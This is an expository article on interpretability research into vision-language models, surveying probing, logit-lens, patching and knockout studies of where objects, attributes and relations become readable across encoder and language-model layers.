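# Where in Their Layers Multimodal Transformers Represent Objects, Attributes and Relations

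## How an image passes through a multimodal transformer and how its layers are read

A multimodal transformer is a neural network that processes images and text as sequences of vectors. The most widely used kind today is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes a picture and a question and generates a text answer. The vectors pass through dozens of layers, each of which changes them slightly. Since at least 2020, researchers have examined these intermediate vectors to find where a model first links an object in the picture to its name, where it encodes attributes such as the object's colour or shape, and where it encodes the relation between two objects. Their findings depend heavily on which part of the network they examine and which tool they use.

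### From pixels to an answer

A user might give a multimodal transformer a 512 × 512 pixel picture of a red cup to the left of a blue plate and ask, "What colour is the cup?" Qwen3-VL, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, is typical of the present-day models used for this task. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model.

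The vision encoder is itself a transformer. It cuts the picture into a 32 by 32 grid of patches, each 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each of the 1,024 into a vector. At first a vector holds only the colours of its own patch's 256 pixels. The encoder's layers then mix the patches through attention, the operation that lets one position take in information from others. *Reading Images Like Texts* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that attention in a vision encoder normally runs in both directions, so every patch can draw on every other. By the last layer, a vector from the cup's rim may also carry information about the handle or the plate.

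Next the connector, a small trained network of two layers, merges each block of two by two patches into one vector of the width the language model expects. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), this turns a 32 by 32 grid of patches into 256 visual tokens. Each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a cup 128 pixels wide and high fills about sixteen of them. Because the cup has no single position in the sequence, anyone studying what the model encodes about it must pick one of those tokens or average over them.

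The visual tokens then enter the language model, which has 36 layers in the 8-billion-parameter version. They stand in one sequence with the words, and each position in that sequence has a running vector, its residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the idea at the AI company Anthropic. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write it, leaving out normalisation, as

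$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of attention, and $f_i^{\ell}$ is the output of a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. A layer adds to the stream and does not replace it, though an addition can cancel an earlier one. The vector after layer 20 is therefore the original input plus twenty layers' worth of additions, and a property that turns up there may have entered at layer 3, or in the vision encoder before layer 1. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by its unembedding matrix, which has one row for each word or word-piece in the vocabulary. With luck the highest score goes to "red".

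### What causal masking rules out

In the language model, unlike in the vision encoder, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A causal mask enforces this by adding minus infinity to the attention scores of later positions, which makes their attention weights zero.

The visual tokens are ordered row by row, so in the language model a plate token can use information from the cup tokens to its left in the same row, but those cup tokens cannot use information from the plate token.

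The other consequence is that a question placed after the image cannot affect the visual tokens, which are the same at every layer whether the user asks about the cup's colour or its position. The usual order is system prompt, image, question, according to *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025). In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of order in Qwen3-VL-8B by comparing the image's vectors with those the model produces for the image alone. With the question last, the mean cosine similarity was 0.91 (1 would mean the same direction), and the shortfall came from the system prompt. With the question first, it fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 in the most affected patches. Putting the question first therefore changes what the visual tokens encode, but it also lowered the score on NaturalBench, a test built from hard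 pairs of images and questions, from 0.351 to 0.270.

When the image comes before the question, as it usually does, layer-by-layer measurements on visual tokens show what the model encodes about the picture without any influence from the question. Processing that depends on the question must happen at the question tokens and at the last position. In LLaVA-family models, Zhang and colleagues found that general image information moves into the question tokens in the lower layers, and information about the relevant objects follows in the middle layers. They found that the combined result then moves to the last position in higher layers.

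Following an earlier model named DeepStack, Qwen3-VL takes features from three intermediate levels of the vision encoder, passes them through separate connectors and adds them to the visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model. A property that first becomes readable at layer 2 of the language model may therefore have come straight from the encoder, without being computed in the language model.

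Models differ in how much they rely on image features added at later layers rather than at the input. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in each of 64 photographs and supplied the recoloured version only at the input or only at the later layers. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, recolouring at the input changed 65 to 74% of the answers about that object, and recolouring at the later layers changed none. In the original DeepStack, the figures were 5% and 63%. The later features can still affect Qwen's answers. When the object differed in the direction of its stripes, conflicting features at the later layers switched 20% of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers if the image at the input was sharp, and 81% if it was mildly blurred.

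### Objects, attributes and relations

The three categories come from annotating photographs. *Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) collected crowdsourced descriptions of more than 100,000 images and extracted the objects, attributes and relations that people mentioned. An object is a thing with a category name and a region that a box can enclose, like the cup. An attribute is a property that one object has by itself, such as its colour, shape or material, or a state such as standing. A relation joins two objects and runs from a subject to an object. The survey *Scene Graph Generation* (2022) writes these as triplets, so the example becomes ⟨cup, is, red⟩, ⟨plate, is, blue⟩ and ⟨cup, left of, plate⟩.

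Relations can be spatial or semantic. Spatial relations, such as "left of", "behind" and "on", depend on where the two things are. Semantic relations, such as "holding", "riding" and "jumping over", depend on what is happening. A hand holding a cup and a hand beside it can occupy almost the same pixels. *Neural Motifs* (2017) sorted the relations in Visual Genome and found that 50.9% were geometric, 40.9% possessive (a person has an arm or wears a shirt) and only 8.7% semantic. An experimenter who wants to study actions in natural photographs therefore has comparatively few cases to work with, and "using" and "holding" alone made up 32.2% of the semantic relations in Visual Genome.

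The labels don't always separate attributes from relations. One of Visual Genome's own example images lists "behind" among an object's attributes. GQA, a question set that draws on Visual Genome and that many layer studies use, also classes "In which part of the image is the dog?" as an attribute question. An object's position in the image is not a property like colour, but it is not strictly a relation either, because it involves no second object. Results for "attributes" that include such questions are therefore hard to compare with results for colour alone.

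Binding means keeping track of which attribute or position belongs to which object. A model could encode "red", "blue", "cup" and "plate" and still be unable to distinguish a picture of a red cup and a blue plate from one of a blue cup and a red plate. Finding that a layer encodes "red" therefore does not show that the model has bound the color to the right object.

### Why "layer 10" needs a component and a denominator

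Earlier multimodal transformers had a different layout. *Behind the Scene* (Cao, Gan and colleagues, 2020) examined one model of each of the two main designs of 2019 and 2020. UNITER is a single-stream model, in which image regions and words go into one 12-layer transformer and can mix from the first layer on. LXMERT is a two-stream model, which processes image and text in separate stacks and lets them interact only in its last five layers. Both took their image input from an object detector, typically 36 regions per picture. Because the detector had already located the objects before the transformer's first layer, studying these models reveals little about how a transformer assembles an object out of patches.

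CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, processes images and text in separate encoders. Words never attend to image patches, and the two encoders' outputs are compared only as final vectors. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes training CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, with an objective that draws the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. The image encoder has 12 layers in ViT-B/32 and 24 in ViT-L/14, as *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) notes.

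Many later VLMs use such an encoder as their first component. LLaVA-1.5, perhaps the model used most in layer studies, joins CLIP's larger image encoder to a language model through a two-layer connector, according to *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). The 7-billion-parameter version has 24 layers in the image encoder and 32 in the language model, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). "Layer 10 of LLaVA" could therefore mean the tenth layer of the image encoder or the tenth layer of the language model, which comes after the entire encoder.

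Some of the newest models have no vision encoder. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, a single matrix multiplication turns patches of 48 by 48 pixels into inputs for the language model (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). The language model must therefore do the encoder's work itself, and Harwath, Raj and colleagues found that it does so in its early layers (*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, 2026). They gave the model 797 photographs, each after a fitting caption, after wrong captions or after none. Gemma's input format puts text first, so the caption could have influenced the image's vectors from layer 1, but it had little effect in the early layers. The similarity of the image's vectors between conditions stayed close to 1 until layer 12 of 48 and then dropped quickly.

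To compare models of different size, researchers often divide the layer number by the number of layers in the component. This gives the relative depth:

| Model and component | Layers | Relative depth of layer 10 | What can have reached an image position by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER, single transformer | 12 | 0.83 | detected regions and all the words |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, image encoder | 24 | 0.42 | image patches only |
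| LLaVA-1.5-7B, language model | 32 | 0.31 | the vision encoder's output and any text before the image |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, language model | 36 | 0.28 | the same, plus the features from the side entrances |
| Gemma 4 12B, whole network | 48 | 0.21 | raw patches and earlier text, the text with little effect |

Relative depth only puts the numbers on a common scale. A depth of 0.3 in a vision encoder is a different stage of image processing from a depth of 0.3 in a language model, and a depth of 0.21 in Gemma 4 12B is closer in function to 0.3 in the vision encoder.

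### Four ways to read a layer

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a classifier that researchers train on vectors from one layer. In the notation of Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, it computes

$$\hat{y} = Wh + b$$

where $h$ is the vector and the training sets $W$ and $b$. To look for colour, one collects visual tokens from many pictures of red, blue and green things, labels them, trains the probe on some pictures and tests it on others. Doing this again at each layer gives a curve of test accuracy, the layer profile, and the first layer at which the curve passes a stated threshold is the onset. A successful probe shows that a property can be read from a layer, which leaves open whether the model uses it there.

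The logit lens needs no training. It takes the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which the model normally applies only after the last layer, and applies it to an earlier vector:

$$z = W_U h_i^{\ell}$$

The entries of $z$ are scores for the words of the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring words serve as a description of the vector. If a visual token from the cup gives punctuation at layer 5 and "cup" at layer 25, the lens shows where that word begins to score highly in the model's output vocabulary. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out in *LatentLens* that the lens works best in late layers, so failing to find a word in an early layer is only weak evidence that the vector doesn't encode the concept. Vectors inside the vision encoder are not in the language model's space, so Li and colleagues remove the encoder's layers above a chosen one, send the output of the remaining layers through the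 connector and read the words at a late layer of the language model. They plot their curves over encoder layers, but the vectors behind each point have also passed through much of a language model.

Activation patching is an intervention. The researcher runs the model on an input $x$ and on a counterfactual $x'$, copies a vector from the second run into the first at layer $\ell$, and lets the first run continue:

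$$\hat{y}_{\text{int}} = f\big(x;\ h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell(x')\big)$$

If the answer changes to match the second input, the copied vector carries information that affects the answer. Cui and colleagues used this method on Qwen2-VL-7B with pictures of three coloured squares and a question about the colour of the square at a given position. The second input had different colours and asked about a different position, and they copied only the last token's vector. Copying it at layers 0 to 19 had no effect. At layers 20 to 22, the model answered the second question using the first picture's colours. From layer 23 on, it gave the second input's answer. The last token's vector therefore carries the position of the square before it carries the colour. This is the order in which the model retrieves an answer, and the visual tokens may have come to encode position and colour in a different order.

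Attention knockout cuts a connection where patching changes a content. For a set $T$ of receiving positions and a set $S$ of sources, the researcher alters the mask so that

$$M_{t,s} = -\infty \quad \text{for } t \in T,\ s \in S$$

at the chosen layers, and watches how much worse the answers get. A drop shows that the answer depends on information passing directly from $S$ to $T$ in those layers. One common choice, which *Instruction Anchor* (2026) follows, is to cut a window of three layers at a time and move it up through the network. Abhinandan and colleagues cut all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B's language model at once, on 250 yes-or-no questions. With the question after the image, blocking the last position's attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, and blocking its attention to the image had no effect. The model still needed the picture for these questions.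 The likelier reading is that what it needed had already reached the question tokens, and a knockout leaves such detours open.

Suppose someone trains probes for "cup", "red" and "left of", and applies each one at every layer of the vision encoder and then of the language model. Each probe gives a layer profile with its own onset. Do these profiles reveal an order in which the model processes the picture, and if so, what is it?

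## The case that objects come first, and attributes and relations later

The most intuitive order is objects first, then attributes and relations. "Left of" relates two things, so a model must identify a cup and a plate before it can represent one as left of the other. Attributes seem to depend on objects too. A small elephant is bigger than a large mouse, so a model can classify something as small only after identifying what kind of thing it is. A model that has identified a banana can also predict that it is yellow. On this view, the probe for "cup" should succeed at an earlier layer than the probes for "red" and "left of".

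### What the names of objects reveal

Annotated photographs give the argument some statistical support. *Neural Motifs* measured how well one can guess the relations in Visual Genome from object names alone, without the picture. The most frequent relation for a given pair of names was correct 70% of the time, and the five most frequent included the correct one 97% of the time. Relations revealed much less about objects. "Man" and "shirt" all but settle "wearing", whereas "on" fits a great many pairs. The paper's own model works in the same order. For an image $x$ it proposes boxes $b$, then gives them object labels $c$, and only then predicts the relations $r$ between them:

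$$p(b, c, r \mid x) = p(b \mid x)\; p(c \mid b, x)\; p(r \mid b, c, x)$$

This is the chain rule of probability, which would hold equally if relations came before labels. The equation describes a convenient order of work, but it can't show that a trained network follows that order.

Finding an object is also different from naming it. *RelateAnything* (2026) describes a relation model that receives regions of an image but not the names of the objects in them. The paper compares it with a lookup table that receives the correct names but no image, and returns the most common relation for each pair. On one of three benchmarks, the table got 50.9% of individual relations right and the model 43.3%. When every type of relation counted equally, the model scored 31.6% and the table 20.7%. So names are enough to guess the common relations, but the rarer ones require the image.

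The same model has a path that lets the two objects' features select a relation word directly. Disabling that path lowered accuracy on individual relations by about 0.1%, while supplying features from a different image lowered it by 44 to 68%. The model may still recognise the objects. A table of its most common answer for each pair of object names reproduced about 69% of its answers, so it probably recovers a good deal about object categories from the pixels. It needs two regions to relate but does so without being given the objects' names.

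### Two stages in same-different tasks

The experimental case began with vision transformers that had no language model attached. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) trained them on two same-different tasks, using objects that each had one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. In the simpler task, a picture held two objects, and the answer was "same" only if both colour and shape matched. The harder task, relational match-to-sample, showed two pairs of objects. The model had to judge each pair and then compare the judgements, so a pair of identical red stars and a pair of identical blue crosses counted as "same".

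The encoders had 12 layers and differed in their pretraining. CLIP learned from captions. DINO and its successor DINOv2 learned from images alone, by producing similar vectors for different crops of the same picture, and MAE learned to fill in hidden patches. Another encoder learned to classify photographs, and one started from random weights. After fine-tuning on 6,400 images, the CLIP and DINOv2 encoders scored above 98% on both tasks.

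Lepori and colleagues then measured which patches each object's patches attended to. In the CLIP encoder, attention within an object peaked at layer 3, counting from 0. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaked at layer 6 in the simpler task. In the harder task, it peaked at layer 5, followed by attention between the two pairs. They call the early layers a perceptual stage and the later ones a relational stage.

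To find out what the perceptual stage produces, the researchers trained an intervention that isolates the part of an object's vectors carrying its colour and replaces it with the same part from an object in another picture. If a picture holds a red cross and a blue cross, replacing blue with red should change the model's answer from "different" to "same". In the CLIP encoder's early layers, the intervention could change either colour or shape without disturbing the other. From layer 5 on, it did no better than chance, apparently because the model had already compared the objects.

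The comparison was partly independent of the particular colours and shapes. When the researchers inserted invented colours or shapes, each made by adding the vectors of two real ones, the encoder could still distinguish matching objects from non-matching ones. Averages of real vectors worked less well, and random vectors failed. In the harder task, a linear probe could read whether a pair was "same" or "different" almost perfectly from layer 5 onward. Adding the probe's "different" direction to the vectors of a matching pair reliably changed the encoder's judgement of that pair at layer 5, but not in deeper layers.

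Lepori and colleagues showed what happens when a stage is missing by training encoders from random weights on only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour. They tried two extra training signals. One rewarded the encoder for storing colour and shape separately at layer 3, and the other for attending first within objects, then between the objects of a pair, then between pairs.

| Extra training signal | Test accuracy, simpler task | Test accuracy, harder task |
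|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 50.1% (chance) |
| Separate colour and shape | 94.6% | 54.4% |
| Staged attention | 93.9% | 50.1% |
| Both | not reported | 94.1% |

Either signal was enough for a single comparison, but comparing comparisons required both. On this harder task, the researchers also tested the parts of the attention signal separately. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed either the reward for separate colour and shape or the reward for attention between the objects of a pair. Removing the reward for attention within objects lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points, even though that reward most directly encouraged the encoder to assemble whole objects.

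Other encoders also solved the tasks without the two stages. DINO and MAE mixed attention within and between objects throughout their layers, yet scored 95.6% and 98.0% on the simpler task and 87.7% and 93.4% on the harder one. Having both stages did not guarantee success either. DINOv2 showed both but scored 48% on realistic 3D scenes that none of the encoders had trained on, while CLIP scored 93.9%. Lepori and colleagues suspect that the stages come from the amount of pretraining data, since CLIP was pretrained on 400 million images and DINOv2 on 142 million, but DINO and MAE on 1.28 million.

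These experiments support the claim that relations come last, at least for encoders fine-tuned on a task that requires a comparison, but not the claim that attributes come after objects. The objects had no everyday names to recognise, and the early layers encoded them by their colour and shape. In this account, attributes belong to the perceptual stage, and the relational stage compares them.

### Objects and patterns in generative models

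Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, found a similar order in current VLMs not trained on the task. They showed a model two sample images that shared a pattern, such as small-large-small, and gave both the same made-up name. The model then had to choose which of two further images should also get that name. One repeated the pattern with new shapes, and the other reused the samples' shapes in a different pattern.

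At each layer, the researchers took the vector at the last token of each image and measured how similar the four vectors were. The instruction came after all four images, so it could not have influenced these vectors. In two Qwen3.5 models, the samples' vectors were closer to that of the image with the reused shapes in earlier layers, and closer to that of the image with the shared pattern in later layers. This switch occurred at a relative depth of about 0.45 in the 4-billion-parameter model, which chose the shared pattern 77.3% of the time, and at about 0.30 in the 9-billion-parameter model, which chose it 89.3% of the time. It did not occur in the 0.8-billion-parameter model, whose choices were at chance.

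Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the relational signal overwrites the earlier object signal, but their measure can't establish that. They score each layer by correlating its six pairwise similarities with two ideal patterns, one for shared objects and one for shared relations. These patterns correlate with each other at −0.5, so when one score rises the other tends to fall. The later layers could still contain information about the objects that the relational similarity outweighs.

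Their interventions are stronger evidence that the later layers matter. In Gemma-4-26B, which has 30 layers, they copied the output of one attention head at a time from a run in which the two candidate images had swapped places. The head that most favoured the reused shapes was in layer 12, and the one that most favoured the shared pattern was in layer 28. In each of seven models, the strongest relational head was in the second half of the network. On a demanding subset of the trials, disabling the three strongest relational heads in Gemma-4-26B reduced its choice of the shared pattern from 100% to 50%, which is chance. With those heads still disabled, it returned to 100% when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, so it can also work out the pattern in text without them.

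In this experiment too, "object" means a combination of colour, size and shape, and the relation is a pattern among colours and sizes. The experiment shows that surface features dominate before abstract patterns do, but it does not test relations such as "left of" or "holding", and it does not separately measure object recognition.

### Photographs and printed words

In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) measured recognition in three vision encoders of about a billion parameters each, trained on the same data with different objectives: CLIP, DINO and MAE. Because an image encoder accepts only pixels, they made pictures of the word "horse" with varying fonts, sizes and backgrounds, and passed them through the same encoder as photographs of horses. Cross-modal alignment in this study therefore means that a photograph and a picture of the printed word have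 similar vectors, and it does not involve CLIP's text encoder.

The main test used 143 object categories with 50 photographs each. At every layer, the researchers trained a linear classifier on photographs and tested it on printed words, then did the reverse and averaged the two results. They also ran each kind of image against itself, to see when the encoder recognises objects and when it recognises words. Because their tasks have different numbers of possible answers, they converted accuracy into what they call percentage accuracy gain:

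$$\text{PAG} = \frac{\text{Acc} - \text{Acc}_{\text{base}}}{100 - \text{Acc}_{\text{base}}}$$

where $\text{Acc}_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. With 143 categories, guessing is right 0.7% of the time, so an accuracy of 50% gives a PAG of 0.50. With four categories, the same accuracy gives only 0.33.

In CLIP, recognition of photographs rose steeply from a relative depth of 0.4 and recognition of printed words from 0.6. Transfer between the two increased noticeably only after 0.9. These depths mark where the curves start to climb, so they are less precise than onsets defined by a stated threshold. The same order appeared with the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. DINO and MAE recognised both photographs and words well by a depth of 0.6 to 0.7, but transfer stayed near chance at every layer.

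A model could link a photograph to a word just because it responds to how the letters look. To check this, Karki and colleagues paired 90 category names with unrelated words that differ by one letter, such as "horse" and "house". In the early and middle layers, a photograph of a horse was about equally similar to both words. It became more similar to the correct word only in CLIP's deepest layers.

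Such a link can also form without captions. A DINO model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 8 billion images alone, showed transfer in its deep layers, though models with 300 million and 2 billion parameters did not. Separately trained vision and language models show a comparable pattern. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), early vision layers predicted every language-model layer poorly, and later vision layers matched the later language layers best.

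This is good evidence that CLIP's encoder can sort photographs by category long before it places them near the printed name. The study's evidence on attributes and relations comes from a different test. Karki and colleagues composed scenes from photographs of 20 kinds of fruit and paired them with printed descriptions that varied in number ("3 apples"), size ("tiny orange") or direction ("apple right of banana"). At each layer, they checked whether the description most similar to each scene was the right one, and whether the scene most similar to each description was the right one. CLIP rose well above chance only in its deepest layers, and its scores were low throughout. It scored highest on number, lower on size and clearly lowest on direction. DINO and MAE stayed near chance.

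### Why relations may only look late

The 0.4 for objects and the 0.9 for relations come from different tests, so the gap between them does not show that relations take another half of the network. The object test compared photographs with photographs, while the fruit test matched photographs with printed phrases. Photographs and printed words only begin to align after 0.9, so the fruit test could hardly succeed earlier, even if the encoder represented the position of every apple from its first layers. A test comparable to the object one would use a probe for number, size and direction trained on images alone.

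When all three tests use printed words, the order largely disappears, and object names, sizes and directions all become retrievable in roughly the same deep layers. Also, of the three properties, only direction is a relation in the usual sense, because it joins two objects. Number describes a group, and "tiny" describes one fruit against a fixed canvas.

The way the tests were built also made direction the hardest. Twenty fruits and four numbers or sizes give 80 labels, so a random choice is right 1.25% of the time. The direction test used every ordered pair of different fruits in four directions, which makes 20 × 19 × 4 = 1,520 labels and a chance rate of 0.07%. The scores are retrieval rates and, unlike the classification scores, were not corrected for chance. "Apple right of banana" and "banana left of apple" also count as different labels although they describe the same layout, so even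 an encoder that represented every layout perfectly would pick the expected label only about half the time.

Another reason for the weak scores on direction, according to Karki and colleagues, is that web captions rarely specify it. Matching such captions gives an encoder little training in linking a layout to the words "right of". *Relational Visual Similarity* (2025) gives this explanation some support. It fine-tuned CLIP and DINO on captions describing the relational structure of pictures, and both became better at matching pictures by that structure. They still did worse than a model built on a VLM, which the paper attributes to the language model's knowledge. Training text seems to account for part of the weakness, and we can't determine from a low score on relations how much is due to the order of processing.

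The evidence that attributes come after objects is weaker. In a few logit-lens read-outs, an object's name appears at an earlier layer than its colour. Song (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, found that later layers of VLMs selectively strengthen the object attributes that matter for the task, and an intervention showed that this affects the answers. But a layer can only strengthen an attribute that earlier layers already encode, so the result concerns when the model uses an attribute rather than when it first encodes it.

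A model can mark where an object is without encoding what it is, which is the strongest challenge to the idea that it must identify things before relating them. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, showed Qwen2-VL-7B a grid of six objects with a caption that described five of them, and examined the last token, where the model had to describe the sixth. That token's vectors separated most clearly by the sixth object's position at layers 19 and 20, and by its colour and shape at layers 23 to 27. Cui and colleagues saw the same order when they patched the last token of this model.

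To test whether the marker for position is independent of content, Assouel and colleagues used pictures of four objects in a two-by-two grid. They compared the attention keys (the vectors that determine which patches other tokens attend to) at two positions and averaged the difference over many pictures. They then used this average difference to swap the two objects' positions inside the model without changing the pixels. When asked for the colour of one object, the model gave the colour of the other, with success scores of 93 to 99% for swaps at layers 21 to 28. A relation such as "left of" could in principle be computed from such markers without information about what the objects are.

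In the same model, the order reversed at the caption words that described an object. There, early layers mainly represented the object's colour and shape, and intermediate layers mainly represented its position. Those words supply the colour and shape, and the model has to find where such an object is. At the last token, the model has to determine which position remains before it can retrieve what is there.

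## The case that attributes come first and objects are assembled from them

A patch of 14 by 14 pixels is large enough to show that something is brown or furry, but usually too small to show that it is a bear. This is the starting point for the opposite view, that a vision encoder first detects local colours and textures that many kinds of object share, then combines them across patches until they identify one kind of object. Li and colleagues defend this view in *Reading Images Like Texts* and call the two stages attribute recognition and semantic disambiguation.

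Li and colleagues compare the process to how people see separate elements as one whole, which Gestalt psychology studies. People tend to group elements that look alike (similarity) or lie close together (proximity), and they fill in the gaps of an incomplete figure (closure). The researchers suggest that attention groups patches in a comparable way, because it gives more weight to patches with similar vectors and often to nearby ones. Knowledge stored in the encoder's weights would then provide closure, for example by linking a child's feet to a body several rows of patches away.

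### Reading the encoder one layer at a time

Their main experiment applies the truncation method described earlier to LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose encoder divides an image into 24 by 24 patches. For each encoder layer $\ell$, the researchers delete the layers above it and send the 576 remaining vectors through the model's own connector. They then use the logit lens at layer 25 of the language model to find the highest-scoring word for each patch. They tried every layer on 500 images and chose layer 25 because object names appeared there in large numbers. This gives a token map, a grid with one word per cell. In the maps from the first few encoder layers, most cells hold punctuation or blanks. Words such as "fur" and "yellow" appear towards the middle layers, and names such as "bear" and "rock" replace them in deeper ones.

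To measure the change, Li and colleagues made two word lists for each main object $m$ in a picture: $A_m$ holds its attribute words and $R_m$ the words that name it. If $n(w)$ is the number of patches that decode to the word $w$, and the picture has $N$ patches, the two ratios are

$$r_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\sum_{w \in A_m} n(w), \qquad r_R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\sum_{w \in R_m} n(w)$$

Suppose a picture has only 16 patches and a bear fills four of them. Counting only the words for the bear, with "fur" as an attribute word and "bear" as the object's name, the ratios might change like this:

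| Encoder layer | Words at the four bear patches | $r_A$ | $r_R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | fur, fur, paw, bear | 2/16 = 0.125 | 1/16 = 0.0625 |
| Deep | bear, bear, bear, bear | 0 | 4/16 = 0.25 |

"Paw" is on neither list, so it does not count until it turns into "bear".

On 50 images from GQA, the ratio of attribute words began to rise at encoder layer 5, peaked near layer 15 and then dropped suddenly as object names replaced them. A second test used POPE, a set of questions about whether a named object is in a picture. The researchers answered "yes" if any patch decoded to the object's name or a synonym, and "no" otherwise. Accuracy stayed at about 50% or below until near layer 12, then climbed almost to the level the model reaches when it answers normally. Since attribute words were still increasing between layers 12 and 15, the two stages overlap.

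### What the word counts leave out

Each patch contributes only its highest-scoring word, so it cannot count toward both attributes and objects. When "bear" outscores "fur", the attribute ratio falls even if the vector encodes the fur just as well as before. The drop after layer 15 therefore does not show that the encoder discards attributes.

The early result on POPE is also weaker than it looks. If every patch decodes to punctuation, the procedure answers "no" to every question, which is right half the time because half of the objects are absent. An accuracy of 50% then means that the language model produced no object names, but the encoder may still have information about the objects.

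It is also debatable whether "fur" is an attribute. "Yellow" clearly describes a property, but fur is something a bear has, much like a paw. Li and colleagues count "fur" as an attribute word, yet they count "paw", "nose" and "head" towards the bear when they colour in each object's region. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) classes a dog's nose as an object, like the dog itself, and has a separate category for recurring textures. If "fur" is a part, some of the evidence shows parts coming before wholes rather than attributes coming before objects. Separate curves for colours, materials and parts would help to settle this, but the published curve combines all the attribute words. Even with the whole encoder in place, the token map of a bear includes "fur", "ears" and "face" among the many cells that read "bear".

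### A connector trained on a different layer

A more serious problem is that LLaVA's connector was trained only on the output of one late encoder layer, the second to last according to *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). When it receives vectors from layer 8 instead, the poor fit may produce meaningless words.

Li and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the residual stream makes their method reasonable, because the vector that the connector normally receives, $h^{L}$, contains the output of the earlier layer $\ell$:

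$$h^{L} = h^{\ell} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\left(a^{k} + f^{k}\right)$$

From this they infer that the connector must have learned to handle early layers too.

The equation is right, but the inference doesn't follow, because the connector was trained to translate only the whole sum, not $h^{\ell}$ alone. It contains a non-linear step, so its output for the sum is not the sum of its outputs for the separate terms. Later layers may also cancel part of $h^{\ell}$ or move its information into directions that the connector translates better.

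A patch's vector contains colour information from the start, so if the connector could translate early layers well, colour words should appear immediately. But attribute words only begin to increase at layer 5. The method therefore misses information already in the vectors, and it could miss early information about objects in the same way.

The connector between a vision encoder and a language model can make objects much easier for a linear probe to identify, provided that it fits the vectors it receives. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders and VLMs*, trained linear probes to identify objects at successive points in the VLM mPLUG-Owl. The probes did poorly on the vision encoder's output and much better immediately after the connector.

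The obvious control is to train a new connector for every encoder layer, which Li and colleagues considered too laborious. Chen, Lin and colleagues had already done something close to this for a different purpose. They trained 24 small VLMs, each of which took its image input from a different layer of CLIP ViT-L/14. Each had its own connector and a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 558,000 captioned images and then 665,000 examples of instructions. The scores below are for POPE and for TextVQA, which asks about writing in a picture:

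| Encoder layer | POPE score | TextVQA score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 75.2 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 77.5 | 9.0 |
| 12 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| 16 | 84.3 | 28.1 |
| 20 | 84.8 | 32.1 |
| 23 | 84.0 | 33.7 |

The ability to read text is nearly flat up to layer 10 and then rises quickly, so this method can reveal a sudden onset, but it shows none for the presence of objects. The POPE score rises by about ten points between layers 1 and 12, where the truncation method found almost nothing, and levels off around layer 16. The separate training runs add some noise, with dips of about three points at layers 19 and 21.

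This control is also limited, because Chen, Lin and colleagues trained the language model along with the connector, so it may have learned to do some of the recognition that the deleted encoder layers would have done. The scores show that useful information about objects builds up gradually from early on, but not at which layer the encoder itself has identified a bear. Layer 12 is therefore best understood as the point where LLaVA's existing connector and language model begin to turn the encoder's vectors into object names. The rise in photograph recognition that Karki and colleagues found with classifiers would start somewhat earlier, at about layer 10 in an encoder of this size.

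### Colours, textures and objects without a connector

Other studies find the same general order without using a connector or a language model. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) examined four encoders with 12 layers each: CLIP, DINOv2, MAE and one trained to classify labelled photographs. To label each neuron, they found the images that activated it most, out of about 113,000, and used CLIP's image and text encoders to choose the word that best matched those images from a list of 20,000. They kept only the better-fitting labels, which left 310 to 330 labelled neurons out of 768 in a typical layer.

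In all four encoders, colours were the main category in layer 1 and had almost disappeared by the last layer. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and in MAE they accounted for almost half of the labelled neurons in the middle layers. Objects, animals and plants became dominant in the late layers. The early layers had fewer than 100 different labels, and this number roughly doubled in later layers. Many neurons in the early layers shared a label. For example, 19 neurons in layer 1 of the encoder trained on labelled photographs had the label "green".

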